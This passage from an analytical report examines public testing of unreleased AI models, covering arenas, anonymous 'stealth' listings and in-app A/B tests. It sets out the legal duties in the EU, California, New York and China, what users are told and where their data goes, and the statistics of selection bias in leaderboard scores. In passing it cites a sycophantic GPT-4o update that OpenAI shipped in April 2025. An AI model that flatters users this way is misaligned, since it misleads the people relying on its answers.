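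The other argument, which applies only to anonymous tests, is that a company using a code name is not a provider, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market "under its own name or trademark". Read literally, that definition would let any seller escape the Act by hiding its identity. A court would have good reason to treat the code name as the company's own label, or to look at who controls the model. The guidelines treat a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository as the provider, and do not make this depend on the model's name.

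Even if the platform is American, when it offers the model to people in the EU, the Commission regards the original developer as having placed the model on the EU market, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution there. A developer that wants to stay outside the Act should put the exclusion in its contract and check that the platform blocks users in the EU. If the platform ignores a clear exclusion, the Commission may treat the platform as the provider.

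An A/B test of a new model inside the company's own app is the kind of public test the Act most plainly covers, and the kind users are least likely to notice. Under Recital 97, which the guidelines quote, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into one of its own systems and that system is on the market. The app carries the company's name, and its users are ordinary customers.

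The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a retuned variant of a released model such as GPT-4o would not have been a new market placement. The provider's existing duties continue, and it must keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date as the variants change. The same rule works against a provider with a new base model. If an arena entry counts as placement, the first checkpoint entered puts the model on the market, and the provider cannot treat ten other checkpoints from the same run as separate, unreleased models.

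Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act can apply even earlier, when a developer's own staff use a system. On that view, a public test would clearly trigger the Act. The paper also argues that Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, does not cover research aimed at a product. The exemption would then cover almost no test in which a company is choosing what to launch. Apollo acknowledges that whether the Act covers internal use remains an open question.

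### What the EU duties require and when

A provider with a model on the market must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Publishing this summary is awkward for a code-named model in the same way as publishing California's report. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

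The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass that threshold, even if the model is secret from the public. This may be before training ends. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most big developers use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The version published in July 2025 requires signatories to send a safety report to the Commission's AI Office by the time they place a model on the market. A signatory acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report. If an arena entry counts as placing the model on the market, the report is due by the first battle, often weeks before the launch.

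Some of the Code's other commitments apply before a model is placed on the market. Signatories must assess risks "[a]long the entire model lifecycle" and go ahead with development, supply or use only if they find the risks acceptable (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A signatory that persuades the Commission that its test was not a market placement has therefore postponed its report, but it still needed to assess the risks before the test.

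Image generators need an extra check because, since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned placing on the market a system that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended to make such material, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make it and lack adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists refusal training and output filters among the possible safeguards, and an early checkpoint may have neither. Article 60 does not exempt even an approved test from the ban.

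### Chinese models on foreign platforms

China regulates public AI services rather than model releases. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Companies that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public are exempt.

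A Chinese company that runs an A/B test in its own domestic app is therefore already within the filing system, though it is arguable whether a changed variant requires an amended filing. Whether the Measures cover the stealth listings of Zhipu, Xiaomi and Ant Group on OpenRouter depends on where the public is, not on the developer's nationality. A listing closed to mainland users falls outside them. If mainland programmers can use a listing, a regulator could argue that the developer is offering them a service through an intermediary. The Measures also let the authorities act against services from abroad, but enforcement is much easier against a developer with offices in Beijing than against an American platform.

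### Bills in the US Congress

No federal statute requires a safety report before a developer releases a model, so the only federal laws that apply to a public test are general ones, such as the ban on deceptive commercial practices. The Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace differing state laws, and a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California's SB 53 remains in force.

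A federal act could add to the legal duties that apply to a public test or remove some of them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying the most powerful systems unless they took part in a government testing programme. A bill that only overrode state laws would remove the Californian and New York duties without replacing them. The effect of any bill on a public test would depend on its definition of deployment, any exception for evaluation, and its clause on state law. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

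### Channel by channel

The table assumes that the model is above the relevant compute threshold and that its users are in the jurisdiction concerned. "Clear" means that duties tied to release or public service apply, "arguable" means that the law can be read either way, and "unregulated" means that no such duty applies.

| Channel | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) | EU | China | US federal law |
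|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Arguable, exclusion likely | Arguable, but company filing required | Arguable, guidelines favour a duty | Arguable if open to mainland users, otherwise unregulated | Unregulated |
| Stealth listing | Arguable, exclusion doubtful | Arguable, but company filing required | Arguable, guidelines favour a duty | Arguable if open to mainland users, otherwise unregulated | Unregulated |
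| A/B test of a new model | Arguable, duty likely | Arguable, but company filing required | Clear | Clear | Unregulated |
| A/B test of a minor update | Unregulated | Unregulated, apart from company filing | Clear, existing duties continue | Arguable, filing may need amending | Unregulated |

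## What users are told and where their data goes

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act mostly require a provider to report to regulators or publish documents. A user of a code-named model depends more on the platform's terms and privacy policy. Few people read such documents, and *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that reading them would take hundreds of hours.

### The notices in each channel

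Arena is fairly open about unreleased models. It explains in its *FAQ* that models with code names are pre-release versions, and presents them as early access. But a visitor starting a battle can't tell whether either model is unreleased, and sees the code name only after voting. The *FAQ* doesn't warn that unreleased models may have had less safety testing. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* warns of inaccurate or inappropriate answers, but that warning covers every model on the site.

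People who choose a stealth listing know that the provider is withholding its name. Under OpenRouter's licence of 14 September, the provider keeps their prompts in full if the listing discloses their use in training. The licence bars users from submitting health, financial or other sensitive information, or data about children under 13. It contains no warning about weaker safeguards.

Companies say little about experiments in the terms of their consumer apps. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT users outside Europe, don't mention A/B tests or unreleased models. The terms let OpenAI use conversations to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services. Users can opt out of having their conversations train models, but the terms offer no similar opt-out for A/B tests.

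Anthropic's *Data policies* let Claude's consumer users choose whether their conversations are used for training, but not which version of the model answers them. According to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), Anthropic trains on their conversations unless they opt out. Google's privacy notice for Gemini lets Google use conversations to develop its products, and human reviewers read some of those conversations. The Gemini app has sometimes labelled a model "experimental", which informs people who select that model but not people Google randomly assigns to a variant.

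| Channel | Does the user learn that the model is unreleased? | Does the user learn that safeguards may differ? | Who receives the conversation? | May it train models? | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | From the FAQ, or a code name after voting | No | Arena and the provider, possibly the public | Yes | 18 or the legal age to contract |
| Stealth listing | The listing calls it a preview | No | OpenRouter and the unnamed provider | If the listing says so | None in the stealth licence |
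| ChatGPT | Not from the terms | No | OpenAI | Unless the user opts out | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 |
| Claude | Only if the app labels it | General warnings of error only | Anthropic | If the user's setting allows it | 18 |
| Gemini | Only if the app labels it | General warnings of error only | Google | If the user's setting allows it | 13, or younger with a supervised account |

### One prompt's route through Arena

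Suppose a visitor to Arena writes that she is Dana Reyes, the only midwife on a small island, and that she gave a patient the wrong dose last night. She asks for help writing to her manager. Arena's terms forbid entering medical details or other sensitive personal information, but people in trouble don't usually read the terms before asking for help.

Arena receives Dana's prompt along with technical data such as her IP address, then sends the prompt to two models, one of them unreleased. By using the site, she has authorised Arena to share what she writes with the companies behind those models and accepted that they may have no duty to keep it confidential.

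The models need Dana's text to answer it. Arena says it removes personal data before sharing conversation data with providers and researchers, but it doesn't say it filters live requests. So if the provider runs the unreleased model on its own servers, it probably receives her name within seconds. Only a contract could then stop the provider from keeping the original text, and users can't see that contract.

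Dana reads the answers and may vote. According to Arena's *Privacy Policy*, the company can also record whether she highlighted or copied an answer. Arena cleans conversation data with software, such as Google's Sensitive Data Protection service, that is good at finding names, phone numbers and card numbers. But the software could easily delete "Dana Reyes" and leave "the only midwife on a small island", which identifies her to anyone who lives there and may identify her patient too.

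Arena also releases some of its data to researchers and the public, including the text of prompts. In its FAQ, it promises to de-identify anything it shares publicly or with a provider. But in its privacy policy, it reserves the right to share users' content "and other personal information" with providers, and says it doesn't necessarily control what they do with it. The promise may cover only the cleaned data that Arena sends later, while the policy also covers live requests. Arena should clarify whether the promise is limited in this way.

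Arena refers users to a provider's own privacy policy for details of how the provider uses their data. This doesn't help Dana when the provider is anonymous, because she sees only a code name. By the time she sees it, the provider already has her prompt.

A stealth listing protects the text of a prompt less than it protects the user's identity. Under the licence, any personal data in a prompt goes to the provider, and users must confirm that they have permission to submit other people's information. The provider sees a scrambled identifier in place of the user's identity, and OpenRouter says it will contractually forbid providers from identifying anyone.

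If the identifier stays the same from one prompt to the next, it also links everything a person has sent. Suppose each prompt has a 1% chance of including the user's name. After 100 prompts, the chance that at least one has included it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and that one prompt is enough to identify who sent the other 99.

### Ox Alpha's conflicting terms

It can be hard to find out what happens to a prompt. Users of Ox Alpha, the free model that Zhipu offered anonymously in August 2026, could read two incompatible promises about data retention. OpenRouter said in its listing that the provider retained prompts and answers but did not use them for training. According to 极客公园, OpenCode, a coding agent that offered the same model, emphasised zero data retention.

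OpenCode's claim resembled its usual policy. An earlier version of its page *Reliable optimized models for coding agents* promised that providers did not keep users' data or train on it, "with the following exceptions". Free stealth models were probably among these exceptions. In older documentation, OpenCode told users that the team behind one such model, Code Supernova, was using the free period to collect feedback and improve the model.

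OpenRouter's own documents may have conflicted too. Its listing referred users to the stealth licence for all uses other than training. *Une IA anonyme a récolté le code de milliers de développeurs*, published by Le Recul, a French site that checks claims about AI, reports that the licence then in force, dated 6 July, allowed training on users' content. The September version is clearer because it lets a provider train on that content only if the listing discloses it.

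Le Recul also describes a viral video that told viewers the model retained nothing. The site suggests that people took "not used for training" to mean "not kept". A company that never trains on a prompt may still hold a copy, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

Neither the listing nor the September licence specifies how long a provider may keep prompts or in which country it may store them. When *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) described the terms on 22 August, outsiders still disagreed about whether Zhipu or Microsoft had made the model, so users couldn't tell whether Chinese or American law applied to their code. *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (TechNode, 2026) named Zhipu on 27 August, too late for users who had already sent code and whose employers forbid sending it to one of those countries.

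Companies have more to lose than hobbyists. 极客公园 cites a developer on Reddit who pointed out that a firm's code and business data need compliance approval, and that an anonymous model may be gone before the approval comes through. Until a platform resolves conflicting statements like these, a careful user should assume the least protective one is true.

### What research ethics requires

In the United States, federal regulations called the Common Rule govern most publicly funded research on people. An independent committee, the institutional review board, must approve a study in advance. Researchers must normally tell participants the study's purpose, length and foreseeable risks, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Participants must be free to refuse or leave without penalty.

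The rule lets a review board waive consent if the study poses minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead otherwise and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers explain the study to participants afterwards. Withholding a model's name to avoid brand bias could meet those conditions if the model is safe enough to keep the risk minimal.

The Common Rule usually doesn't cover company product tests, because they receive no federal money and aim to improve a product, while the rule defines research as work designed to contribute to general knowledge. Maryland extends the federal requirements to privately funded research, but a company there can still argue that its product test isn't research. The EU requires informed consent for certain tests of high-risk AI systems, but this requirement doesn't normally cover a general chatbot.

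### The Facebook experiment

The best-known dispute over this gap followed a paper by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users so that some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. The researchers then counted emotional words in what the users wrote.

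People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The largest effect, a fall of about one positive word per thousand, is tiny, but an average can't show whether someone who was already depressed had a much worse week.

The paper treated users' agreement to Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Forbes later reported that Facebook had added "research" to the policy's list of uses only in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, had decided its review board did not need to approve the project because Facebook had collected the data itself. The journal then published an expression of concern. It acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but said the company's practices might not have been fully consistent with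 informed consent and the freedom to opt out.

Facebook had a reasonable defence of the experiment, since its software already chose which posts people saw and there was no neutral feed to disturb. The company could have changed the selection for every user without asking anyone or measuring the effect, and few people would have noticed.

### Do people object to the experiment or to the model?

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, has argued that the public often judges experiments more harshly than untested decisions. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 people, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. The director could print the steps on the doctors' badges or on a poster.

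Most participants accepted either measure when it applied to all patients. Many more objected when the director randomly assigned each patient one of the two to find out which saved more lives. The pattern persisted even when participants had no reason to prefer either option. One partial explanation was that people thought a policy needed consent if it applied to half a population but not if it applied to everyone.

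Meyer's argument is persuasive for an A/B test between two reviewed variants. OpenAI didn't ask for individual consent when it gave everyone the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. It would be odd to require such consent for the earlier test, which gave the same model to far fewer people. A general notice with a way to opt out is a more reasonable requirement for such tests.

The argument depends on both options being acceptable on their own, so it doesn't cover an unreviewed checkpoint. If no doctor had checked the hospital's poster, people would be right to object to a randomised trial of it, just as they would to hanging it in every room. The problem in both cases would be the lack of review, which calling the trial an experiment wouldn't fix.

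Other researchers doubt that people dislike experiments as such. *Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) found that people objected to a company's experiment no more than to its worst condition. Meyer and colleagues disputed that conclusion, but the disagreement hardly matters for an unreviewed model. If people judge an experiment by its worst condition, they should reject one that includes an unacceptable model, and Meyer and colleagues' argument doesn't justify such an experiment either.

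A provider knows much more about its current model, which has passed a review and served users for months, than about a new variant, even if it is running the test to find out whether the variant is worse. Testing is a good way to learn which model people prefer, but a provider that doesn't know whether one of them will encourage a suicidal user has reason to finish the review first.

The argument about randomisation also leaves out who receives the data. A person might send code to Microsoft but refuse to send it to Zhipu, or the reverse. An anonymous listing takes that choice away, even if both models are equally safe. Even visitors to an arena, who came to compare unnamed models, have not agreed to use one that nobody has checked.

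### Someone harmed by a model without a name

Suppose an unreleased model in an arena tells a visitor to take a dangerous mixture of medicines. If the visitor is alarmed and closes the page without voting, they don't learn even the model's code name. A visitor who votes would see the code name, but it may be meaningless a month later, once the test is over.

Arena could probably identify the model from its records, but it disclaims responsibility for other companies' models and their answers. It generally caps its liability at the greatest of $100, the amount the user paid in the previous three months, and any applicable statutory remedy. The cap doesn't apply to death or injury caused by Arena's negligence. The terms give an email address for complaints and require arbitration for most disputes. To bring a claim against the provider, a user would first need its name. A court or arbitrator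 might order Arena to disclose it, but few people would start legal proceedings over a frightening answer.

Europeans may have a quicker way to find out which companies received their data. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Austria's postal service, that people who ask where a company sent their personal data are generally entitled to the recipients' names. A European user could ask Arena or OpenRouter for this, but the platform might reply that the conversation isn't personal data or that the name is a trade secret. Arena also warns that it may be unable to verify the identity of someone without an account.

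Users of a stealth listing select the model by its label and may learn the provider's name later, as Ox Alpha's users did. The licence forbids them to publish "confidential technical information" about a stealth model's performance. OpenRouter may have meant benchmark results or inside knowledge, but a cautious developer could read the clause as a ban on describing a dangerous fault. The licence should explicitly exempt safety reports.

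In an A/B test, users know which company to complain to but can't show which variant answered them. If staff try the same question on the standard version and get a harmless reply, they may wrongly conclude that the complaint is mistaken. Not knowing the variant also affects the public record, because people harmed by the same one have no easy way to discover the connection.

### Remedies that keep the test blind

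Telling people that a model may be unreleased need not spoil a comparison. Arena could display the same notice above every battle that one of the models may be unreleased and that its maker may not have finished testing it. Because the notice would also appear when both models are public, it would not reveal whether either one is unreleased. A product that runs A/B tests could put a similar notice in its settings, with a switch to opt out. The results would then describe only users who did not opt out, but the company could still assign those users to different versions at random.

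A permanent, visible label for each model would help with complaints but would let voters recognise the model from one battle to the next. A receipt number for each conversation would avoid this. The platform would store the number with the model's identity, and the provider could match it to its own record of the checkpoint. The user would see only the number and would not have to vote to see it. This remedy probably offers the most benefit for the effort of those discussed here, since the companies already log most of the information it needs.

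A report button beside each answer could send the receipt number automatically, so that the user doesn't have to know who made the model. The platform would tell the user when it had passed the report on. It should keep its own records after the test ends, with strict limits on access. Deleting everything immediately would protect privacy but make later complaints impossible to investigate.

Providers will resist naming models that they tested and abandoned, since the names could reveal their plans to competitors. A fixed delay would address most of that concern. The platform could publish the provider's name at launch or after six months, whichever came first, and disclose it earlier to a regulator or a user with a credible claim of injury. Ox Alpha's provider identified itself within a week, so a long period of secrecy isn't always necessary.

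Data terms need a fixed format as well. Each listing should specify whether the provider keeps prompts, for how long and in which country, and whether it trains on them. Any service that passes the model on, as OpenCode did, should have to show the same statement. If the provider won't name the country because that would reveal its identity, the listing should at least warn users not to submit anything that must stay in a particular jurisdiction.

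Writing "18+" in the terms doesn't reliably exclude minors, because children can lie about their age. An app can also keep accounts that appear to belong to minors out of its A/B tests, and use a classifier to send conversations about self-harm, delusions or medical emergencies to the released model. The classifier will miss some of these conversations, so it can't replace the safety review. Because of these exclusions, a good A/B result isn't evidence of how the variant treats children or people in crisis. If the launched product will serve them, the company has to rely on the test conversations from its safety review for that evidence.

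## Testing many variants and publishing the best

When a provider tests several variants on Arena, the public sees a score only for the one it releases. Each score depends partly on luck. The variant with the highest score has usually been luckier than the rest, so its score tends to be too high even if every vote was honest.

### How luck adds up

Suppose 27 people each toss a fair coin 1,000 times. The average person gets 500 heads, but the luckiest of the 27 typically gets about 532. If that person tossed the coin another 1,000 times, the best prediction would be 500 heads.

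The same thing happens if a provider enters 27 identical copies of a model and each plays 1,000 battles against an equally good opponent. The luckiest copy should win about 53.2% of its battles, which gives it a score about 22 points too high. A score based on 1,000 battles has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean.

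A single test has about a 2.3% chance of overshooting by 22 points or more. With 27 tests, the chance that at least one overshoots by that much is 1 − 0.9772^27, or about 46%. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the 2025 paper that brought this problem to wide attention, includes a general proof that the expected highest score is above the expected score of a single entry whenever scores vary. The proof uses the fact that if F is the chance that one score falls below a certain level, the chance that all N scores do is F^N, which is smaller.

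| Identical variants tested | Expected overstatement, 1,000 votes each | Expected overstatement, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The first few extra variants inflate the published score the most. With 1,000 votes per variant, going from one variant to ten adds 17 points, while the next 40 add only about eight.

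The published margin of error does little to correct for choosing the highest of many scores, because the interval is centred on a score raised by luck. If 27 variants are equally good, a 95% interval around the highest score contains the true score only about half the time (0.975^27 is 0.50). The interval would be correct for a variant the provider had picked before seeing any votes.

These figures are approximate. Ties reduce the noise slightly. LMArena's weighting of battles, which its *Leaderboard Changelog* dates to July 2025, widened its intervals.

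### When the variants really differ

Developers rarely test identical copies. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. Luck adds to that spread, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 22.8 points. The highest measured score should then be about 46 points above the average.

Quality and luck contribute to this lead in proportion to their variances of 400 and 121. Quality therefore accounts for about 77% of the lead, or 35 points, and luck for the other 11. Luck adds half as many points as it did for identical copies, because a better variant needs less luck to win.

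If a provider knew every variant's true score, it could pick one about 40 points above the average. Choosing by arena votes gains 35 of those points, so an arena test is a good way to choose among variants that differ this much. However, the winner's arena score is still about 11 points above its true score, and a 95% interval around the arena score contains the true score about 86% of the time.

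Suppose a competitor enters a single model with a true score of 1,470, while the first company's 27 variants average 1,450. If those variants are identical, the company can expect to publish a score of about 1,472 and take the lead with a model that is 20 points worse. If they differ as described, it can expect to publish about 1,496 for a model whose true score is about 1,485, which is better than the competitor's. The leaderboard shows one score per company in both cases, so a reader can't tell which has happened.

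### Adding fresh votes or starting again

Votes cast after the release didn't affect which variant was chosen, so luck is as likely to lower the score they produce as to raise it. Arena can combine these votes with the earlier ones or use only the new ones.

If Arena adds the new votes to the old ones, the overstatement shrinks to a fraction of its original size equal to the old votes' share of the total. With 1,000 old votes and 1,000 new ones, half of it remains. If Arena discards the old votes, the overstatement disappears at once, but the score has a wider margin of error because it rests on fewer votes.

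| Fresh votes | Luck left if added to 1,000 old votes, identical variants | Luck left if added, variants that differ | Margin of error if fresh votes replace the old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 points | 11 points | No score yet |
| 1,000 | 11 points | 5 points | ±22 points |
| 2,000 | 7 points | 4 points | ±15 points |
| 4,000 | 4 points | 2 points | ±11 points |
| 9,000 | 2 points | 1 point | ±7 points |

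Discarding the old votes improves accuracy only in some cases. If the variants are identical, a score based on fresh votes alone has a smaller typical error than the combined score once there are about 450 fresh votes. If the variants differ by 20 points, the combined score has a slightly smaller typical error for any number of fresh votes, because the old votes add more information than bias.

For a ranking of competing companies, though, there is still a good case for using only fresh votes. The error in a score based on fresh votes alone is equally likely to help or hurt any company, while the remaining error in a combined score favours whoever tested the most variants. Using only fresh votes also avoids mixing votes on a test version with votes on a product that may differ from it.

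### The private variants behind Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* grew out of a complaint by Cohere, a Canadian AI company. In late 2024, Cohere noticed that its Aya Expanse model was appearing in fewer battles than it expected. Its staff contacted the organisers that November and, in the discussions that followed, learned that some providers were privately testing several variants at once. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticises, and the paper discloses that some of them had submitted models to the arena.

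The researchers combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. LMArena left private tests out of the data it released, so they also wrote a program that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025. It collected 5,864 battles, and in each one it asked the models who they were and who had trained them. LMArena throws out battles in which a model reveals its identity, and as a further precaution the program voted only for ties.

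Judging by the answers, Meta had 27 private models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. Google had ten private models, Amazon had seven, and xAI and the start-up Reka had one each. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Cohere had four on the main leaderboard, all part of the study.

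They also point to circumstantial evidence from before the study period. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took the lead the next day. A company can hardly train a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing more than one version.

A model's answers about its own origins are unreliable evidence. Answers from LMArena's own experimental routers, which pass each prompt to one of several models, mostly named ChatGPT. Meta's total is more convincing because the answers under most of its labels repeatedly named Llama or Meta, but the researchers got no usable answer from 14 other private models. Meta may also look unusual partly because the three months happened to come before its big launch.

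The 27 variants also didn't all get the same test. One of them, kronus, identified itself 73 times, while seven whose labels begin with "unicorn-engine" did so only 18 times in total, so Meta may have withdrawn some variants early. And because Llama 4 was a family of models, the 27 may not all have been competing for one place on the leaderboard. The worked example above therefore doesn't reconstruct Meta's gain. Calculating that gain would require the scores and vote counts of all 27 variants, which remain private.

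### From 100 simulated points to 50

The researchers did not have those scores, so they simulated the gain. They drew variants' scores at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of variants from one to 50. The simulated gain depends almost entirely on how much they let the scores vary.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on LMArena's objections to the simulation, describes the original result as a gain of 100 points from 20 variants. In the revised paper of May 2025, an appendix gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, but the main text still gives about 100 points from only ten. The simulation would have to assume a standard deviation of about 27 points to produce the first gain and about 65 to produce the second.

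A spread of 65 points seems implausible for finalists from one company that had already passed internal tests, because two such variants would typically differ by more than 70 points. The lower figure is more believable, though the paper reports no measurement of the spread. When Singh, Nan and colleagues presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, their slides instead illustrated the problem with a simulated contest between two companies and a set of real submissions.

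### Two experiments with Aya Vision

Cohere made the real submissions in March 2025. It entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that reads images, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers stopped at two copies to avoid wasting more of the volunteers' time.

LMArena replied that the paper had left out the margins of error, and gave the scores as 1069 ± 27 and 1054, with a margin of about 20 points. Neither side explains why their figures for the lower score differ by two points. With these margins, the gap between the scores has a 95% margin of error of about ±34 points, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a third of the time.

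The experiment demonstrated ordinary sampling noise, as LMArena argued. But selection bias comes from this noise, and it grows as margins of error widen. A provider that published only the 1069 would have reported a score 8.5 points above the average of its two tests, even though the model had not improved.

Cohere also entered two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had reached the final round under the company's internal measures, and each was slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models ranked between them. If the margins of error were similar to those for the small model, the 38-point gap is just large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

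The researchers present this gap as a realistic estimate of what a provider can gain by testing several variants. The gap also supports LMArena's case, because the public's votes apparently showed a difference between the two finalists that Cohere's internal tests had not. A company that released the better one would give its users a model they preferred.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect, the charge of secrecy, and the assumption that picking a winner is a kind of cheating. (It also rejects the paper's figures on how much data each company receives and how much training on that data helps, which concern a different advantage.)

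LMArena ran its own simulation with identical models, starting from real arena data. It found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, roughly a tenth of the 100-point figure it was responding to. LMArena expected this gain to fall to zero as new votes arrived.

The two sides are much closer than those numbers suggest. The revised paper's appendix also considers 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, and gives a figure of 17.7 points. It uses a standard approximation, √(2 ln N), that is too high for so few variants. The exact expected value is about 14 points. If 30% of battles end in ties, the noise shrinks and the value falls to about 12, almost the same as LMArena's. *Feedback on Figure 7* also gives a formula of the same form, in which the bias grows with √(log M / n), where M is the number of variants and n is the number of votes.

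The paper and LMArena disagree about what counts as bias. In its example of variants that differ by 20 points, the paper's appendix puts the bias from testing 50 of them at about 56 points. An exact calculation puts the top-scoring variant about 47 points above the average variant, and 43 of those points are real while only four are luck. The paper counts the whole lead as bias, so it concludes that the bias never vanishes, however many votes are collected. LMArena concludes that the bias does vanish as votes accumulate, because it counts only the luck.

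LMArena's definition is the right one for someone deciding which model to use, because a customer gets the released variant and has no reason to care how the rejected ones scored. The paper's definition suits a researcher who wants to know which company has the better training method. That researcher should compare typical variants, or the best of equal numbers, because otherwise a company can rank higher just by testing more variants. Even the real part of the lead measures only what Arena's visitors prefer.

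LMArena was too quick to dismiss the effect of luck, however. Its estimate of an 11-point overstatement assumes 3,000 votes per variant, but Arena now regards a rating as potentially stable after 1,000. With that many votes, the same calculation gives about 19 points. New votes also reduce the overstatement only gradually if Arena adds them to the old ones. After 3,000 votes before release and 2,000 afterwards, three-fifths of the overstatement would remain, or about seven of LMArena's 11 points.

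Each side is partly right about secrecy. The paper describes an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on 1 March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for. That policy did provide for private results and withdrawals (LMSYS, 2024). But LMArena also promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests the old version had not made this clear.

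LMArena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is good evidence that Cohere was not denied private testing in 2025, but weaker evidence about earlier practice, because the researchers report that Cohere had never entered a private variant before their study.

LMArena's last argument was that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. The worked example supports this when variants really differ, since testing 27 of them raises the quality of the model users get by 35 points. But the argument only justifies running the tests, not publishing the winner's test score as if the company had made a single attempt. A second round of votes on the winner would give an unbiased score.

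### Two proposals and Arena's rules

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider may test, for example to three at a time.

Limiting companies to three variants per launch, rather than 27, would reduce the points that the best of a set of identical copies gains by luck from 22 to nine. But users would also get a weaker model. When variants differ by 20 points, the best of three is really about 15 points better than the average, while the best of 27 is about 35 points better. A rule that only limited simultaneous tests would achieve little, because a company could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three.

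Publishing every score is the better proposal, because it would let readers correct for luck while leaving providers free to test. But competitors would learn about unfinished models, which might lead companies to test elsewhere. Arena could avoid most of this by publishing the scores without code names on the day a model launches, since readers need only the number of variants and the spread of their scores.

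Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its rules of April 2026 still keep test scores private and set no numerical limit on variants. They also do not ban entering the same checkpoint twice under different labels, which Cohere did. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a reworded version of the rules that was online in October 2026, changes none of these points.

LMArena did change how it presents the scores. Before the dispute, it listed a model once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so the launch-day score could rest entirely on the votes that had helped the company choose that model. In its policy of 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) said it would mark such a score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if the company had been testing more than ten models at once.

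Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates the current "preliminary" label to 18 September 2025. The label covers every model tested anonymously before release, including those from companies with ten or fewer variants, which the earlier rule did not cover. However, it requires only "enough" fresh votes, whereas the earlier rule set a specific number. The label also looks the same whether a company tested one variant or 27. Arena explains that scores may shift as prompts and votes evolve, but does not mention that a company may have chosen its best-scoring variant for release.

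The rules do not specify whether Arena drops the old votes when it removes the mark. Arena can do so, as it showed in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason in the changelog. Doing this for every model tested before release would remove the selection bias completely.

Arena could also settle much of the argument by publishing how much preliminary scores change, on average, once fresh votes replace the old ones. It already has the data, and it could group the results by how many variants each provider had tested without naming any company. If selection matters as little as Arena claims, scores should fall only slightly on average.

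### Selling evaluations to the companies on the leaderboard

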